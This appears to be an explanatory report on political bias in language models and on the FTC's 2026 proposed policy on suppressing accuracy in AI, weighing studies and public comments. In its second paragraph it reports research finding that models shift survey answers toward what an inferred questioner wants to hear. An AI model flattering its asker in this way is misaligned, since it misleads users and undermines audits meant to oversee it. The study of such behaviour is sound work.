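A model that shows a political lean on one test may not show it on another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on a Swiss political questionnaire and nine leading models on 48 real Swiss referendum questions. The models leaned left on the questionnaire but were mostly near the centre on the referendums, and a model's position on one did not predict its position on the other. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which looks more like caution about change than a partisan lean.

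Models also change their answers depending on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave models survey questions while varying the description of the questioner, who might be, for example, a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. As the descriptions became more Republican, fewer of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. A strongly Republican description changed the answers a lot, but replacing a neutral academic with someone from a liberal think tank changed them little. Part of the slant in earlier studies may therefore come from models inferring that the questioner is a left-leaning academic and saying what that person wants to hear.

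In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) offer a way to separate political slant from a response to the facts. A researcher can't change whether a tariff raises prices, but can vary a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. The resulting changes in the advice show how much the AI responds to the truth.

Journalists at the Washington Post tested chatbots on controversial topics in 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides. Grok gave more right-leaning responses, according to Jewish World Review, although Grok 4 had scored 96% on Anthropic's test. The tests may have used different versions of Grok, but a model can also write equally good essays for both sides and still lean in its own answers.

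### Reward models trained on truth

If accurate answers tended to favour the left, training a model only to be truthful might make it lean left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) examined this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using small models that are now old. They trained reward models, which score text so that developers can decide what behaviour to reinforce in post-training. Each model learned from one of four datasets to score true statements higher than false ones. The datasets covered science, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI models.

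The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, written by GPT-3.5 and matched by topic. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of four datasets and three model sizes, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

The left lean might come from an artefact in the data. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also trained a simple model that uses only runs of up to three words. If false statements and right-leaning ones shared distinctive words, such as "not", the simple model should have leaned left too. It did on the AI-written facts, but its results on the other three datasets had no clear relation to the larger models' lean. Wording therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the lean, though a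 larger model can detect differences in tone that three-word runs miss. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements in a more factual tone, which would be an artefact in the test rather than in the training data.

The paper's regression implies that the left lean was about three and a half times as large for labour unions as for climate change, and that it reversed for the death penalty and taxation. If the lean arose because left-leaning statements are true more often, it should be largest where a dispute is mainly about facts. Disputes about the death penalty and unions are largely about values, and a dataset of scientific facts can't settle them.

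The models may instead have learned to associate truthfulness with left-leaning views earlier in training. If encyclopedic and scientific writing on the web tends to appear alongside left-leaning views, a model that learns to reward one might also reward the other. Human ratings could add to the slant, since three existing reward models trained on people's preferences also leaned left. Fulay and colleagues did not identify the cause. Training the same models to reward falsehoods would be a useful control. If they still leaned left, the truthfulness training could not be responsible.

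Later work mostly supports an explanation based on training. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study which found that models tend to adopt the perspectives of the companies and countries that build them. Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute notes that fairly cheap further training can move a model to the left, the centre or the right. Neither finding would be likely if the facts alone determined a model's slant. The turnabout tests are stronger evidence, because the models leaned left even when the evidence on each side was matched. But none of this work repeated the reward model experiment, so the cause of that result is still unknown.

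### Accuracy without a neutral point

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that full neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. People disagree about what is neutral, and training data, algorithms and user interactions all introduce biases. But Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so developers can still approximate it. Two possible approximations are Anthropic's symmetry and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's equal approval, which can favour different answers.

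*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) goes too far in arguing that political bias cannot be well defined because neutrality is not. A model that rates the same proof differently depending on its author's politics is biased by any reasonable standard, and we can recognise that bias without locating the political centre.

Factual accuracy doesn't need a neutral point either. Anyone can check an unemployment figure without knowing which party it helps. Rozado and Tetlock also point out that being neutral about a false view, such as that the Earth is flat, is not the same as being accurate. This reply to Fisher and colleagues works well for single claims, but a longer answer also has to select facts. Suppose a rise in the minimum wage increased pay for 100,000 workers and cost 5,000 others their jobs. A model could give only one of these figures without writing a false sentence,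 but OpenAI would count that as bias if the user hadn't asked for one side.

Researchers could measure some of the harm by asking readers afterwards to estimate both figures, since both have true values. But no measurement can settle how many lost jobs the pay rise is worth, so a developer has to decide whether the model should decline to answer that question, set out several views or take a side.

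## Does correcting a model for bias suppress accurate output?

Since 2025, the US federal government has argued that some attempts to make AI models less biased make them less truthful. This position has led to two executive orders, a dispute with Colorado and a proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the order names ideas the administration objects to, such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". The order also gives vendors the option of disclosing a model's system prompt to show what judgements they built in.

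In a second order, in December 2025, Trump directed the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models", according to the FTC (2026). The main target was Colorado, which had passed a law in May 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado repealed it on May 14, 2026 and enacted a replacement, which Tech Policy Press describes as tying bias to existing civil rights laws. PPC Land (2026) reports that the replacement takes effect in January 2027 and that the FTC thinks it raises many of the same concerns.

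On July 1, 2026, the FTC released its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Public comments were due by July 31, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the agency as processing them. In August, according to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the FTC issued a separate statement on disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a rule can be discriminatory because of its effects. At the end of August, the FTC's entry in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still described the accuracy statement as a proposal and gave no effective date.

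### The FTC's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC's reasoning, which the law firm ZwillGen summarises critically in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), is roughly as follows.

1. AI companies represent, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Users reasonably believe this and rely on the output, mostly without checking it.
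3. A company that steers its system towards an objective that users neither set nor expect produces worse output.
4. A company that does so without disclosing it is therefore likely to deceive its users.

Motive doesn't matter, so a company could not defend itself by saying that it was trying to comply with a state law. The FTC adds that Section 5 would override a state law requiring such deception.

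The third premise covers only aims that users would not expect. The FTC accepts that AI systems balance accuracy against other aims, such as clarity and brevity, and that users often expect this. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the FTC as saying that a user may even want something inaccurate, for instance as entertainment. The FTC's examples of aims it objects to include a developer training a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts, and a company putting "equity" ahead of accuracy.

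The FTC exempts hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, because it attributes them to the limits of the technology rather than to a decision to pursue some other aim. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) points out that a company can still deceive people by overstating its model's accuracy.

But developers have some control over how often a model hallucinates. ZwillGen notes that they choose how confident it must be before it answers. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but 72 of 75 if it declined the 25 it was least sure of. A developer who makes it answer everything because users dislike refusals puts popularity ahead of accuracy, and gets 20 false answers instead of 3. Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia warn in a joint comment that hallucinations may become avoidable, and that leaving them in would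 then be a design choice (State Attorneys General, 2026).

The FTC also lets companies avoid deception by disclosing what their models aim at. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a company could not bury the disclosure in its terms of service, and the more it conflicted with what users expect, the more prominent it would have to be. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object to making companies announce that they have put ideology ahead of accuracy, but are more open to making them disclose facts, such as the system prompt.

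This allowance means that inaccuracy and deception are separate charges. A company deceives a lender if it falsely promises that its model ignores applicants' age, even if the model's predictions are excellent. It deceives nobody by openly selling a model for writing alternative history. The claim that steering makes the output worse appears only in the third premise.

Some critics say the FTC lacks the power to act on the argument, even if the argument is right. The State Attorneys General say that only Congress or a court can decide that federal law overrides a state's. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, adds that a company could obey both federal law and Colorado's by following Colorado's and disclosing that it does. Others object on free speech grounds. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a future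 FTC could use the same power against what models say about vaccines or climate science. Purnell and Thierer (2026), writing for a free-market think tank in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, agree with the FTC in opposing a patchwork of state laws and that Colorado put demographic outcomes ahead of accuracy. But they argue that companies have a constitutional right to build their own values into software, as video game makers do, and that the FTC would end up judging whether each model matched its maker's stated ideology.

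### What companies promise and users expect

Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, agrees that a company can deceive users by hiding what it designed a system to do. But he doubts that the whole industry has made the promise in the first premise. Some of the advertising the FTC quotes, such as "Like an expert in your pocket", is what lawyers call puffery, a boast that ordinary customers don't take seriously. When an implied promise isn't clear from an ad's words, the FTC's 1983 policy on deception requires evidence, such as a survey, of how customers understand the ad.

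Companies also promise different things. xAI advertises its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", while Anthropic says it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that customers choose between products partly based on such differences. This objection limits the first premise to companies that have made a specific promise. The premise would still cover a company that advertises answers free of any political aim and then secretly trains its model to favour one party.

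To support the second premise, the FTC cites a news article reporting that 91% of users did not fact-check an AI system's output. The National Consumer Law Center points out in its comment, NCLC (2026), that the figure comes from one study of one company's users. The study tracked only 11 of the 24 habits that the company associates with using AI well, and would not have counted users who checked the output by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 76% of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

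The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that broadly supports the proposal, has better evidence that people rely on AI. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) cites Pew Research Center findings that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries in search results, and that users click on a summary's sources only 1% of the time. People may well distrust AI in general and still accept a particular answer because checking it takes effort.

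However, relying on an answer doesn't show what people believe about the developer's aims. Sayyed notes that they may equally expect a system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. In another poll that NCLC cites, 75% of people supported making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions about housing, loans and jobs does not discriminate. Federal law also encourages lenders to test their own systems for discrimination, so a bank that buys a credit model might expect someone to have corrected it for bias.

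The FTC could therefore fill the gap in its second premise by surveying people about specific products. The results would probably depend on the task. Users who want a children's story may not mind if the developer aimed for a mix of characters, but users who ask for a crime rate presumably expect the developer to have aimed for the right number.

### Worse than what?

The third premise depends on having a baseline to compare the steered output with. The State Attorneys General argue that no neutral model exists, because developers shape the output when they choose the training data and at every later stage. ZwillGen calls the whole process "design choices (or “steering”) all the way down", and says developers have to build accuracy in.

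Evidence from FDD, which supports the FTC, leads to the same conclusion. FDD found that state-aligned media are overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts. It attributes this to how much these outlets publish and to their lack of paywalls, and wants companies to label answers that rely heavily on adversarial governments' media. A developer who trained a model to give those outlets less weight would make its answers less faithful to its training text, but probably more accurate.

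This refutes the idea that a model starts out accurate and that corrections can only make it less so, but the FTC's argument doesn't depend on that idea. Every map reflects its maker's choices, but deliberately putting a town in the wrong place still makes the map less accurate. If a developer trains a model to understate an unemployment rate, anyone can find the error by looking up the figure, without comparing the model to an untouched one. The objection therefore doesn't refute the third premise for outputs that can be checked against the facts.

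Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that accuracy isn't defined for a language model as a whole. Accuracy is clear enough for a medical classifier that researchers can test on labelled cases, and less clear for software that evaluates job applications. The three groups call it incoherent for a language model's overall behaviour, as it would be for a search engine. They add that the one strict technical sense of accuracy, which they take from Resnik, is closeness to the training text. By that definition, even ordinary post-training would probably reduce accuracy.

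Some questions have no single best answer. ZwillGen, for example, asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. Two added Henry Ford and one added Albert Einstein, and none of the lists is wrong. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise objects that the FTC would have to decide subjectively what counts as the best possible output.

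These objections rule out the charge that a correction has made a language model less accurate in general, but they don't apply to individual statements, which the digital rights groups agree can be accurate or inaccurate. An investigator could ask a model the same 1,000 factual questions before and after a correction and count the errors. Sayyed would limit the FTC to such verifiable claims, including whether a system used the sources it was supposed to use, and would exclude advice, creative writing and opinions.

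The remaining objection is to the third premise itself. NCLC argues that testing a system for bias and correcting it "makes systems more accurate, not less". The attorneys general cite a tool for estimating genetic risk that was less accurate for non-white patients because its training data, though extensive, were racially homogeneous. ZwillGen's main example is face recognition.

These cases show that correcting bias doesn't always lower accuracy. The effect depends on what the developer changes. ZwillGen goes too far in saying that face recognition now works equally well for all groups, since gaps persisted in NIST's tests in 2026. NCLC's claim is also too general, as is the attorneys general's view that adjustments made to obey discrimination law don't reduce accuracy, because statistical parity lowered a perfect model's accuracy to 85% in the two-group example.

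### Which corrections suppress accuracy?

A correction suppresses accuracy if the output makes a claim about the world and the correction moves that claim further from the truth. Many corrections don't meet both conditions.

| Correction | Does the output make a claim about the world? | Does the claim move away from the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a face recognition system on more varied faces | Yes | No, it usually gets closer |
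| Training a health model to predict illness instead of cost | Yes | No, if the aim is to find sick patients |
| Approving more loans to one group without changing the estimates of default | No, it is a decision | Not applicable |
| Lowering one group's estimates of default to match another's | Yes | Yes, if the original estimates were right |
| Putting women in half of a publisher's stories about beekeepers | No | Not applicable |
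| Telling a user that half of beekeepers are women when 40% are | Yes | Yes |

The two rows about loans are easy to confuse. Suppose a software company correctly estimates that 10% of borrowers in group A will default and 20% in group B. A bank with these estimates could still decide to lend to more people in B, perhaps to comply with the law. It would probably make more bad loans, and a developer who counted correct decisions would record a loss of accuracy. That loss is real, but the estimates the bank received are still correct.

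If the software company instead lowers B's estimates to 10% without telling the bank, the bank will expect 100 of every 1,000 borrowers in B to default, but 200 will. All four steps of the FTC's argument then apply if the company sold its numbers as honest estimates. The company could end the deception by telling the bank about the adjustment, but the estimates would still be wrong.

Even in this case, the FTC would first have to establish that the original estimates were right. If the loan records were biased against B, lowering the estimates might bring them closer to the truth, but a test against the same records would not show that improvement.

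The difference between decisions and estimates also matters for state law. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, argues that discrimination laws regulate conduct, such as whom a company hires, and don't force models to produce "false results". The ACLU is right about decisions. In one case that the attorneys general cite, an employer paid $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over software that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. Removing such a rule doesn't conceal any fact about older people. But the ACLU's argument doesn't cover a company that alters its estimates to avoid being sued. IAPP reports that the FTC is concerned that liability for discriminatory outcomes gives companies a reason to do this.

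A law can give companies a reason to falsify estimates without requiring them to do so. A company can often comply by collecting better data, dropping a proxy that adds little or changing a threshold. The digital rights groups and NCLC point out that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires companies to deceive their customers. The FTC's argument might therefore apply to how a particular company responds to Colorado's law, but it doesn't show that the law requires false output.

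Attempts to avoid bias sometimes lead AI models to misrepresent the facts, as with Google's images of Black Vikings and the wrong answers about occupations that Wang and colleagues found. A user who doesn't already know the right answer is unlikely to notice such an error, which is the best argument for the FTC's concern about hidden objectives.

These examples don't show that companies distort facts on purpose. Sayyed notes that the FTC's main evidence that they do is a single news report about one employee's remarks. Google's developers presumably wanted variety in pictures of people and did not intend to falsify history. It is unclear whether the FTC would treat the result as deliberate steering or as a limitation of the technology.

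The FTC also applies its principle unevenly. It exempts cybersecurity restrictions and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, although, as Sayyed observes, an undisclosed safety refusal also steers a user away from what she asked for. Its examples of improper aims all come from the political left, but a model that exaggerates a difference between groups is as inaccurate as one that hides it. Suppose a model makes far too many of the housekeepers it invents Hispanic. Its developer could leave the error alone and call it a technological limitation. A developer who tried to correct it and overshot by a few points could be accused of suppressing accuracy.

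Sayyed would apply the rule to any undisclosed aim, whatever its politics, if evidence shows that users expected something else and that the difference matters to them. Under this rule, the bank that received altered estimates would still have a complaint, but a publisher that asked for women in half of its stories about beekeepers would not.
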